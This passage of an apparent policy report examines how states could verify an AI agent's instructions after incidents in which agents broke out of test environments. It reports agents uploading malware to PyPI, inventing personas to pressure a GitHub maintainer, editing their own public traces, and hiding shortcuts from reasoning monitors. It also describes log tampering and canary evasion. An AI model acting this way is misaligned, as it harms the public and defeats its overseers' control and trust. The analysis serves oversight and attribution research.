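None of the organizations in the first three incidents had detected the activity themselves, according to Lowenstein Sandler's summary of Anthropic's account. However, PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27.

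### Anthropic's change of mind

At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The agents had regularly written in their reasoning that the internet was simulated, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what they believed. Six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) judged the behavior misaligned and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements.

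The company later studied the same transcripts of the first three incidents in a different way. In one experiment, it showed each output that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, by itself, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labeled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 percent of its actions. In one of them, it noticed that the PyPI sign-up page looked like the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea at the next step.

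A second experiment tested whether the belief affected what the model did. Anthropic took the record of the run up to just before the model committed to the malicious upload, edited it to make the surroundings look more real, and had the model continue from there many times. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went on to act outside the sandbox stayed at about 45 percent. The model always abandoned its original route only when Anthropic added a line plainly stating that the computer was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

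Anthropic concluded from results like these that the models had read the evidence in ways that favored continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. Its conclusions varied by model. Opus 4.7 openly recognized that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic paused the record and asked the model whether it was authorized, it said yes three times out of four. When asked who had authorized it, it conceded every time that nobody had. A firm note from the operator forbidding access stopped it completely.

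The internal research model's case shows the risk of trusting a reassuring transcript. The model called off its attack after recognizing a real company's name, which looks like good judgment. But when Anthropic repeatedly replayed the steps that followed, the model backed away in only 5.5 percent of the runs. A claimant could therefore honestly show an affected state the original transcript and still give it far too favorable an impression of how the agent would behave next time.

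A finding that an agent's behavior was misaligned also doesn't mean that it disobeyed instructions. None of the four sets of instructions said which systems were in scope or limited where the agent could search for the flag, so the agents broke no stated rule by entering real systems. Anthropic judged that they should have understood from the situation that real systems were off limits, and Mythos 5 in particular had plenty of evidence. A claimant that says its agent "exceeded its instructions" may likewise be relying on a limit that it never wrote down.

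Anthropic found no sign that the agents in these four incidents had tried to hide what they did or had worked with other agents. This makes the transcripts easier for an investigator to trust, but the finding does not cover the British case, where the same model behaved differently. Mythos 5 was also not always candid when Anthropic questioned it. It admitted possible real-world harm in 27 percent of its answers when told that they were private, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

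Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's quotations and dispute its reading. Repeating the replays requires access to the model, which a state's hacking unit would be very reluctant to give a rival. An outsider with only the transcript could reasonably have stopped at Anthropic's July reading. An AI monitor that Anthropic tried on the same transcript did roughly that, accepting the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and raising no alarm.

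For now, the claim that there were only four such incidents rests almost entirely on Anthropic's word. After missing the January case, the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. METR has agreed to investigate, with more access than most governments would offer each other. This includes wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it.

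### A British government institute reports on its own agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its *Incident Report*, published on August 4, 2026, describes agents that AISI ran and that targeted real people. Of the 2026 cases, this comes closest to a state explaining its own agent, though the agents affected programmers and other members of the public rather than a rival government.

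The institute had set seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks, 122 runs in all. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to press one maintainer into accepting the change, but the maintainer refused.

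AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so this was not an escape. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Its security team noticed the activity on July 28, three days after it began, because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* pointed out that this was odd, because the agents were allowed to use the internet and had no need to disguise their connection. The institute shut everything down within an hour of the alert.

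AISI described the actions as "unsanctioned" and said it had never instructed an agent to deceive anyone, but it had not forbidden deception either. According to the institute's technical report, quoted by Pinsent Masons, another law firm, the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". A reader commenting on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) pointed to an instruction in the same report that told the agents not to give up if their first approach failed. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also made the exercise look impossible to solve by the intended route. Agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too, so the mistake cannot be the whole explanation.

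An unsympathetic government could make the same facts sound like an order by saying that British officials told an agent to hack and keep trying, gave it internet access and removed its filters. But no one has seriously accused Britain of wanting to sabotage a public software project.

AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and said its analysis so far gave a mixed picture. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the agent appeared to have concluded that the programmers were part of the exercise. The question was hard to settle partly because AISI did not have the agents' full reasoning. According to Lowenstein Sandler, AISI received only summaries written by the model providers' systems and cautioned that these might be less faithful than the original.

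A government that rents its model from a company may therefore be unable to produce a complete transcript of its own agent, even if it wants to. Anthropic has said it will assess the Mythos 5 transcripts from the British tests as well. If a state made the claim and a foreign company supplied its model, the affected state would have to decide whether to trust both. The two might also disagree about what the test was meant to be. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported ambiguities in how each side had expected the runs with internet access to work.

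Outsiders could check more about the agents' actions than about their instructions. GitHub confirmed that the agents had violated its terms of service and helped to remove what they had left behind. The maintainer had seen the malicious code. But after somebody challenged one agent, it edited its earlier public activity to look harmless, so GitHub's pages were not a reliable history unless the site kept the earlier versions. AISI said it would bring in METR for an independent review, but the two were still discussing the scope when AISI published.

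### Rogue agents or careless people

Commentators disagreed about how to describe these incidents. OpenAI called the break-in at Hugging Face an "unprecedented incident", according to Fortune, and described it in its technical report as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar saw mainly a failure of containment and argued that familiar security practices still decided the outcome. A news report carried by Country News pointed to the "lax state of safeguards" around testing.

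Others suspected the disclosures were marketing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* relayed the complaint that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's break-ins would have happened without prompting, and an analyst's joke that the companies were competing over who had hacked more. A developer has some reason to make its models sound formidable, but it also has a reason to blame a bad network setting, which is cheaper to fix than a model. TechSpot quoted Anthropic as admitting both to a "failure of operational security" and to models that were not "perfectly aligned".

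Readers can use the published Mythos 5 transcript to blame either the agent or the people who instructed it. The people told the agent to hack, falsely assured it that it was cut off from the internet, and set no limits on where it could look. The agent made a long effort to get onto PyPI. It searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, tried one email provider after another, and published its package long after noticing signs that the internet was real. Readers can accept all of these facts and still disagree about which to treat as the cause, because the transcript doesn't settle that question.

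Changing one factor at a time is more informative. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, which would make the human error a necessary cause. But the choice of model evidently mattered too. When Anthropic rebuilt the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into systems outside the exercise could fall to less than 1 percent of its earlier level when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for a public product. These are the developers' own preliminary tests, and models may act differently when they suspect a simulation. Still, the results suggest that the operator's written instructions can make a large difference, so a decision to leave them out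 is worth investigating.

It matters to an affected state which description is right, because the remedies differ. If the cause was an open connection, the claimant can close it, and the risk from that test is largely gone. If the cause lies in how the model behaves, any other copy could cause the next attack, including copies in military units that the claimant has not mentioned. Even a sincere promise to fix the network would then do very little to prevent another attack. The affected state might reasonably ask the claimant to withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with its internal one.

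Carelessness is also easier to fake than a rogue agent. The tests described here ordinarily had filters turned off, a route to the internet and instructions that didn't mention forbidden targets. An official who wanted an attack without ordering one would arrange the same conditions. The agent's reasoning would look the same whether the carelessness was real or faked, because the agent would have been deceived like everyone else. An investigator would have to find out who opened the connection, who approved the test without those limits and whether anyone had objected. The transcript would not normally show any of this.

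## Ways to prove what an agent was told

On June 17, 2026, AI agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that publishes civil rights statistics about schools. The requests included a failed attempt at a simple SQL injection, which is database code meant to make the server ignore its usual filters. In late May and early June, agents also made crude, apparently unsuccessful attempts to break into the website of Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) described both cases for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*.

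In the Medicare case, the operator came forward and explained its agent's actions, but here outsiders found the traces and had to work out whose agents had left them. An affected state is in the same position as those outsiders until someone contacts it with an explanation it believes.

### What outsiders could learn from the traces

Traces of both attempts survived in the records of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches and stores a page when a visitor asks for it. The agents had relayed their requests to the American and Canadian sites through it. The archive had no stake in the matter, so its records are harder to dispute than either side's logs.

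Some of the traces suggest that the agents were OpenAI's, but such traces can be faked. More than 10,000 of the requests to the Education Department carried a tag beginning with "oai", and DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, attributed the attempted hack to the company's agents. In another case, agents tried to register for data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis under the name "OpenAI Research", according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). Anyone can type a company's name into a form, and a state that wanted to frame a rival could add the same tag to its requests.

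The evidence about Google is weaker. Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) reported that the evidence pointed to Google and OpenAI agents, but researchers could not say with confidence who was responsible. In Transluce's account of the Education Department attempt, the link to Google is a question from DeepSearchQA, a set of web research tasks Google published for testing AI models. Other developers can use the same questions, so a match identifies the test but not who was running it.

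In the Canadian case, the agents were looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of their 899 requests contained attack code. Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled those of agents they had already traced to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials. Canada had no indication that its systems had been compromised, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026).

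In the American case, the traces showed the agents' task clearly. The DeepSearchQA question asks which of four southern states had the most school counselors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment or bullying, and 99.6 percent of the tagged requests used the settings needed to answer it. The operator therefore probably had not told the agents to hack anything.

But the researchers could not see the rest of the instructions, so they could not tell whether the operator had forbidden the agents to get around a block or had rewarded them for doing so. In the 40 seconds before the injection, the agents tried a series of unusual state numbers, including minus one and 999. Without the agents' written reasoning, Cable and colleagues could not explain why.

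A state's hacking unit would not take its tasks from a published test, so investigators would have to infer the instructions from the agent's behavior. This can sometimes work. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) describes a way to recover a user's request from the sequence of websites that a research agent visits, and it still worked when 40 percent of the record was hidden or scrambled. However, the observer has to see the agent's connections to many sites, and the port sees only its own network. The method also recovers only what the user typed, which may not be the whole order.

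An agent's origin is easier to establish than what it was told, because one operator's agents leave similar marks in many places, while an instruction may exist only on the operator's computer. Volunteers search for agents by the odd names the agents give themselves and the phrases they reuse. By early September, the volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

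Linking incidents to an operator by their targets, tactics and timing can be accurate. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined three attempted break-ins at public data providers and used these similarities to link two of them to a group of agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quoted a New York Times report that OpenAI had confirmed all three, including the one that the researchers had not linked directly. When no operator comes forward, the source of the activity can remain unknown. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a series of newspaper searches, published in October, whose model and operator are unknown.

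Public records are also incomplete. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours studying the reported OpenAI activity using only public data. They inferred that the agents had been researching public health and other data, possibly for an evaluation. But some records had been erased or were out of reach, so the researchers could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data.

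### Tracing an agent to an account

If the agent is still active, the affected state can feed it a canary, a distinctive piece of content that will later turn up in the logs of the company whose model the agent uses. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes this method. The port's engineers could leave a file with an unusual name in a folder the agent is likely to open. When the agent reads the folder, it sends the file name to the model as part of its input. An authorized body, such as a police force, then asks the company to search its logs for that name around the time the agent read it. A match identifies the session and the account behind it.

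The narrow time window makes the search practical. Bot Mutiny cites OpenAI as saying that it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended agent activity.

When the operator was not trying to hide, the researchers recovered every random code they had planted in conversations and hacking exercises. Codes on web pages were less reliable because software that extracts or summarizes a page sometimes drops them. An operator who knows about such canaries can also have a program reword everything before the model sees it, which destroys an exact code.

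Chocron and colleagues therefore tested canaries based on meaning or style, such as the purpose and layout of a web page. They secretly chose five properties from a longer list and worked them into what the agent would read. A session counted as a match if the vendor's software detected at least four of the five, or three for conversations.

| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after the operator rewrote every property on the list | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
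|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

An operator who knows the full list of properties can use rewriting to hide quite well in conversations, where each property appears in only a few places. But in separate runs with six planted properties, the same rewriting cut the share of hacking exercises the agent solved from 39 to 17 percent.

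False matches are a bigger obstacle to accusing a state. With a false-match rate of 3.6 percent, a vendor searching 10,000 sessions from the time window would wrongly flag about 360, and the researchers measured that rate on only 150 sessions. They treat the result as a ranked list for the vendor's staff to review. Such a list is a reasonable basis for closing abusive accounts but would be a poor one for retaliation.

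The method also depends on the vendor searching honestly and keeping the request secret from the operator. It does not work if the operator runs the model on its own computers, as a military hacking unit probably would. If the unit rents its model from a company in its own country, that company might report no match even if its logs contain one.

Canary tracing is most promising when a state's agent runs on a foreign company's model, as in the espionage campaign that used Claude. The vendor could then supply the account name and the session log, which should include the instructions the model received. The log would not include what officers said to one another. A state could also use an account in somebody else's name, and the trace would then stop at that name.

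### Logs that show tampering

The remaining evidence has to come from the claimant. One way to judge it is to ask whether it would expose a liar such as an officer who gives the agent the port's passwords and a vague goal: "Find out how this port schedules its cranes, and keep going until you have everything." The officer's colleagues have already tried this wording on a mock port, so they know that the agent usually breaks the scheduling server along the way.

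The claimant could begin with a log in which every entry carries the time and a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a piece of data. Changing one letter of the data changes the hash completely. In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash also depends on the previous one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, computes it roughly like this:

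hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, eₙ)

Here H is the formula, n is the entry's number, eₙ is its content and hₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. If someone edits entry 5 without changing the hashes, a simple check will find the mismatch.

Because the claimant owns the computer, it could write a whole new log and compute fresh hashes for every entry. Only a copy of the original log's latest hash, kept somewhere else, would expose the rewrite. A chain that only the claimant holds is therefore useful against a dishonest employee, or an agent that tampers with its own transcript, but it proves very little about the claimant.

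Even a log that nobody has altered may be incomplete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, treats alteration and incompleteness as separate problems and illustrates them with an imaginary firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The auditor compares three separately written records: the agent's log, the mail system's record of deliveries, and the log of a server that issues permissions. One email appears in the first two with a note that a user clicked to confirm it, but the permission server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the firm's statement.

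The port's own logs serve the same purpose as the mail system. If the claimant deleted from its log a command that the agent had run on the scheduling server, the port's engineers could notice the gap. But no one outside the claimant's agency has a record of the instructions. Under Zhao's rules, a claim is "undecidable" when a record needed to settle it is missing and nothing else contradicts the claim. A no-orders claim that rests only on the claimant's log would usually be undecidable.

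A full log would also expose weaknesses that a hacking agent had found but not used. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends recording an agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Handing over a few selected lines would not be enough, because, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues, the harm lies in a sequence of actions rather than any single one. The *aiAuthZ* design lets an operator erase the contents of old entries but keep their hashes. A similar arrangement would let a claimant withhold the contents of some entries while the affected state could at least count them.

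None of these methods would catch the officer with the vague order. The log would be genuine, but it would show only a request for information, because the conversation about stopping the cranes took place unrecorded in a corridor.

### Hashes lodged in advance

A claimant can avoid suspicion that it rewrote its log by regularly sending the log's latest hash to an outsider before anything goes wrong. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) discusses ways to do this, including time-stamping services, public logs that allow only additions, and blockchains. If a holder in a neutral country received the hash at 9 a.m., and the entries up to that time in the log the claimant produces a week later give the same hash, nobody has changed those entries since 9 a.m.

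The claimant reveals almost nothing by depositing a hash, since the holder cannot recover the text from it. A rival could still guess a short instruction and check whether its hash matches, so the claimant should add random characters to the instruction before computing the hash.

A dishonest claimant could lodge two sets of instructions, one innocent and one explicit, and later produce only the innocent one. To prevent this, the holder would have to accept only one numbered chain of instructions for each agent, and the affected state would need to know how many agents there were. These measures still wouldn't catch a vague order. A lodged hash shows that the text existed before the attack, which makes a carefully prepared alibi look more credible.

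*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a whole data center. The proposed device sits on the cables between the AI chips and the outside world and hashes all traffic in both directions. The rival receives only the hashes. If the rival later challenges a hash, the operator has to send the original data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to the rival. The operator can watch the line that carries the hashes out, so it knows that nothing else is leaving on it.

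The two sides can check such an archive by random sampling. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance of catching at least one in k random challenges is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 3,200 challenges, the rival has a 96 percent chance of detecting an operator that has misreported one record in a thousand. Sampling is good at finding large-scale cheating, but an illegal order may be a single message. If that message were one record among a billion, 3,200 challenges would have about a one in 300,000 chance of finding it. The affected state would do better to challenge everything the agent received in the days before the attack.

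Cankaya and colleagues designed the device for data centers that serve AI models to outside customers. It requires physical monitoring of the building and does not cover computers the operator has not declared. A hacking unit would have to run its agents somewhere else or reveal where they run, which it may consider more damaging than revealing anything in the transcript.

### Signed instructions and permissions

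Lodged hashes show when a text existed but not who approved it, which a digital signature can help establish. An officer signs the instructions with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that whoever holds the secret key approved exactly that text.

Permissions can be more specific than instructions. In Zhao's imaginary firm, an approval specifies the recipient of the email and the hash of the attachment, and a person has to grant it before the agent sends anything. An equivalent approval for a hacking agent would list the networks it may enter and what it may do there. If the port is not on the list, the claimant can show that its formal rules did not authorize the attack.

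The agent must not be able to issue its own approvals, so the *aiAuthZ* design keeps the keys and the rules on a different machine. Agents working in groups also pass instructions and passwords to one another, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) notes that organizations rarely verify those handovers cryptographically. Without such checks, an officer's signature on the first instruction does not prove what the fourth agent in the chain received.

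To show that the port was not on the target list, the claimant might have to reveal the list, which could be the agency's most sensitive document.

A state can stage this evidence fairly easily. The officer would be willing to sign the vague order because it contains nothing incriminating. The officer could also leave the port off the list and make sure that no system enforces the list. The affected state should therefore ask whether the software checked the list before each action or the list was only stored. As Zhao acknowledges, even perfect records would not establish what the person who approved an action understood or intended.

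### Attestation by the chips

So far, the affected state has evidence about the text but does not know whether the claimant gave that text to this model. With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes certificates of this kind for AI workloads, on chips that would reveal tampering with their startup software. A certificate could confirm that the agent used the model and safety settings the claimant described. It need not expose the model, because a hash is enough to identify it.

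The report also describes how to cheat by mixing chips that follow the procedure with malicious ones that don't, and suggests that chips could require certificates from their neighbors. A state could cheat more simply by running the real operation on ordinary computers, then having a certified machine perform a harmless version and presenting that machine's records. To detect this, the affected state would have to match the certified session to the commands in the port's logs, second by second.

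Rivals may not trust each other's chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip verification methods that found no single technique good enough against a highly capable adversary, who could hide a flaw in the silicon itself. A Chinese inspector may reasonably doubt a certificate from an American chip, and vice versa. In the case of the vague order, the certificate would confirm that the agent received a harmless-looking request.

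### Running the agent again

One use of a rerun is to check whether the transcript is genuine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how an operator could report enough detail about a computation that a data center trusted by both sides could repeat part of it and compare the results. If the claimant had deleted the words "stop the cranes" from the instructions, the model's recorded answers might no longer make sense as responses to what was left. The comparison is inexact because the same model can give different answers to the same input, a problem for replays that Cankaya and colleagues mention.

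Investigators can also test how often the agent does harm when given the same task. They would build a copy of the port's network, give the agent its original instructions and run it many times. If it breaks the server in 40 runs out of 100, an accident is at least plausible. If it never does so in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. That result would count against the state's claim but not refute it, even if the agent never suspected it was in a simulation.

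Both sides would have to share secrets. The claimant would supply its model and tools, and the affected state would have to describe its port's network in enough detail for someone to copy it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that such information could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Ideally, the trusted data center would report only whether the work matched, but both governments would have to believe that it leaked nothing else.

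A rerun could help the officer who gave the vague order. The officer chose the wording because it reliably led to an attack, so investigators would see the agent break the server repeatedly without being told to. They would rightly conclude that the agent was dangerous, but they might also conclude that the attack was an accident. To tell whether it was, they would need to find the rehearsals on the mock port.

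### Letting a neutral team in

Finding rehearsals requires access to the building. A neutral team could search for earlier test runs, read messages between officers, and ask who had chosen the wording and why. Inspection is the only method here that could uncover a spoken order, and governments have demanded joint inquiries after accidental strikes for much the same reason. It also exposes more information than any other method here. The two sides could limit that exposure by having the team report only its answers to agreed questions, though the inspectors would still have seen everything.

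The outside inspection of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack suggests what terms an operator might set. OpenAI limited the inspection to June 26 through July 13. Earlier incidents during training, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. METR (2026) took no payment for the work but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Some of the times in Redwood Research's account of the agents' messages are reconstructions, which might not satisfy a rival trying to learn whether an instruction came before or after an attack.

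A state could stage an inspection by choosing the period inspectors may examine and preparing its witnesses. If the rehearsals took place in March, a team allowed to see records only from April onward will not find them. An affected state would want to set the period itself, or at least have the inspectors say publicly what the claimant refused to show them.

### Written reasoning is weak evidence

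An agent's written reasoning can leave out what matters, and training can make it do so. It is therefore weaker evidence than it may appear, even if it includes a line that a claimant will want to show everyone, such as "this goes beyond my task, but I need the data."

Google's October 2026 paper *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run in which a model's written reasoning was accidentally subjected to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, so the drop did not mean it took fewer. Google cited this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

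Google caused this by accident, so a state could presumably do it on purpose. It could train a hacking agent to pursue a certain kind of target while penalizing any mention of that target in its reasoning. The transcript might then show an agent that happened to enter a port's systems while looking for shipping data. A similar training error could also hurt an honest state's case by leaving no explanation in its agent's reasoning of why it broke the server.

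An affected state can still use the reasoning to find leads. If the agent mentions a tool, an earlier test or a colleague's message, investigators can look for it elsewhere. A confession in the transcript deserves more weight than an excuse, since a guilty claimant would have had a reason to remove the confession.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the affected state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the cranes stopped by accident and an 80 percent chance that the claimant staged the accident, the same four-to-one odds on guilt as in the original phone call. The state then receives the claim, a set of logs and the result of a separate check.

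| Evidence | How often it appears after an accident | How often it appears in a staged case | Chance of an accident afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Logs that look innocent | 95% | 30% | about 44% |
| Separate check passed | 90% | 10% | about 88% |

The bare claim doesn't change the odds, because in this example every guilty state would make it too. The affected state starts with odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, that the act was an accident. To account for the logs, it multiplies those odds by 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.17. This gives odds of 0.79, which is a probability of 0.79 / 1.79, or about 44 percent. For the separate check, it multiplies the odds by another 0.90 / 0.10, or 9, which raises the probability to about 88 percent.

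An honest claimant can also fail these tests. After a real accident, the chance of passing both is 0.95 × 0.90, so about one honest claimant in seven would fail at least one. If the logs supported its claim but it failed the separate check, the chance that the event was an accident would drop to about 8 percent. Even an innocent government would therefore take a real risk by agreeing to the separate check.

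The last gain depends on the second check being independent of the first. In the calculation, a claimant that has faked its logs well enough to pass the first check still has only a 10 percent chance of passing the second. But if the second check is a rerun based on an instruction file from the same logs, a claimant that had forged or carefully worded that file might pass half the time. The check would then multiply the odds of an accident by only 0.90 / 0.50, or 1.8, and the chance of an accident would rise from 44 to about 59 percent. If such a claimant passed 90 percent of the time, as often as an honest one, the chance would stay at 44 percent.

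A signed instruction, a hash-chained log and a rerun can look like three pieces of evidence when they all depend on the same file. The vendor's copy of the session would be a better second check on whether the file is genuine, since a claimant that had altered its own records would also have to get the vendor to lie. The vendor's copy would not help with the vague order, because it would contain the same harmless words. To assess that order, the affected state would need evidence of what the officers knew when they wrote it, such as records of the tests on the mock port.

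## Two accidental strikes explained to a rival

In 1999 the United States told China that it had bombed a Chinese embassy by mistake, and in 2022 India told Pakistan that it had accidentally fired a missile into Pakistani territory. Both governments were in much the same position as the official who telephones about the cranes, although neither weapon was an AI agent. Each government admitted that the weapon was its own, denied that anyone had meant it to land where it did, and held most of the evidence.

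### Five bombs on an embassy in Belgrade

In spring 1999 NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, despite China's opposition, to stop Yugoslav forces' attacks on Albanians in Kosovo. Shortly before midnight on May 7, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring at least 20 other people.

Wu (2008) recounts in *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States* that the US ambassador in Beijing, James Sasser, apologized to the Foreign Ministry within hours, on the same morning Chinese time. The CIA director and the defense secretary then issued a joint statement of regret, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright personally carried a letter of apology to the Chinese embassy in Washington.

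Some of these messages undercut the others. In her letter, Albright also defended the air campaign and accused China of siding with the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević. President Bill Clinton expressed regret in brief remarks to reporters, then refused to call the bombing barbaric and applied the word to Milošević's policies instead. According to Wu, Chinese officials found this insincere and thought the joint statement's phrase "deeply regret" fell short of an apology. Chinese state media did not report the American apologies until May 11. By then crowds had damaged the US embassy in Beijing and burned the consul general's residence in Chengdu.

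Clinton also tried to reach President Jiang Zemin on their hotline, but the Chinese side declined to arrange a call. Asked whether Clinton would try again, a White House spokesman said "the ball would be in his court", meaning Jiang's. Jiang took the call on May 14, a week after the bombing. A senior State Department official called the delay "inexplicable" in testimony that the USC US-China Institute republished as *The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing* (1999).

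Wu's chronology suggests a reason for the delay. China's leaders had met on the morning of May 8 and settled on conditions for the United States to meet. Clinton apologized on camera on May 10 and signed a book of condolences on May 13, and Wu thinks these gestures made the call possible. A leader who takes such a call early has to respond to the explanation before deciding whether to believe it. A government trying to explain an AI incident could also find its calls unanswered, even if the hotline works well.

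On May 10 China's foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, gave Sasser four demands: that the United States apologize openly and officially, investigate thoroughly, disclose the detailed results promptly, and severely punish those responsible (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy*, 2000). China also postponed high-level military contacts and arms control talks, and suspended a dialogue on human rights.

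Wu writes that Beijing assumed "rogue elements" in the American military and intelligence services had plotted the attack, so China's leaders did not necessarily think that Clinton had ordered it. To answer that suspicion, a claimant has to show that nobody at any level gave the order, which is much harder than showing that the president didn't.

### The explanation the United States brought to Beijing

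At first the defense secretary, William Cohen, blamed outdated maps and problems verifying targets. On June 16, almost six weeks after the bombing, Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering led a delegation to Beijing and gave a fuller account. *Oral Presentation by Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering on June 17* (Pickering, 1999), the American text, bears the next day's date. Pickering conceded that some early American statements had been "confused and contradictory", and said that a map error was only part of the cause.

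The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that bought military supplies. American intelligence had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the bombs needed exact coordinates. An intelligence officer took three buildings with known addresses about a mile to the east and drew parallel lines from them across a map to Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer wrongly assumed that the house numbers ran the same way on both streets, so the method led to the Chinese embassy, some 300 meters from the real headquarters. The US Army teaches this technique for finding an approximate position on the ground, and Pickering called it totally inappropriate for precision bombing.

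The second failure was in the databases, which staff should have been able to use to catch the first. China had moved its embassy in 1996, but every military and intelligence database still listed it at the old site, because staff had copied the outdated address from one to another. Checking a target against several of them was therefore little better than checking it against one. The worked example of the faked logs had the same weakness, because a second test relied on a file from the first.

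Finally, the reviewers in Europe and at the Pentagon asked how valuable the target was and what stood near it, but none asked whether it was the right building.

Pickering volunteered some embarrassing facts: the embassy's correct address was in the phone book, American diplomats had visited the building, and one intelligence officer had doubted the target's location before the strike. Tenet gave Congress the details in July (*CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*, 1999). The officer remembered that the supply agency was a block away and telephoned the military task force in Naples on May 4. He then left for a training course, and when he called again on the evening of May 7, the aircraft was already on its way. He suspected that the building was the wrong one, but not that it was an embassy.

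The delegation illustrated all this with charts, maps and a satellite photograph, and offered to answer questions. Chinese officials could have redrawn the lines on the map to see whether they led to the embassy. A match would have shown that an officer could make this mistake, but not that one had made it. In the published text, the delegation does not offer to let Chinese officials question the people who had chosen and approved the target. The investigators came from American military and intelligence organizations, and they had not yet interviewed everyone involved.

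### The same errors as evidence for both sides

Pickering argued that the United States had no motive. Clinton had defended closer ties with China against fierce criticism at home, and needed its support in the UN Security Council to end the war. Pickering also rejected the theory of rogue elements, saying it was "just not conceivable" that conspirators had caused all the errors. The errors had arisen in three separate areas, and some dated from 1997, when nobody could have foreseen the war.

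China's government rejected the account point by point. It said that the United States must have known where the embassy was, that American databases distinguished clearly between targets and protected sites, and that a failure at every stage of review was inconceivable. In its reply to a later American briefing, *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs added that the two buildings looked totally different and that it was hard to believe several people had all neglected their duties.

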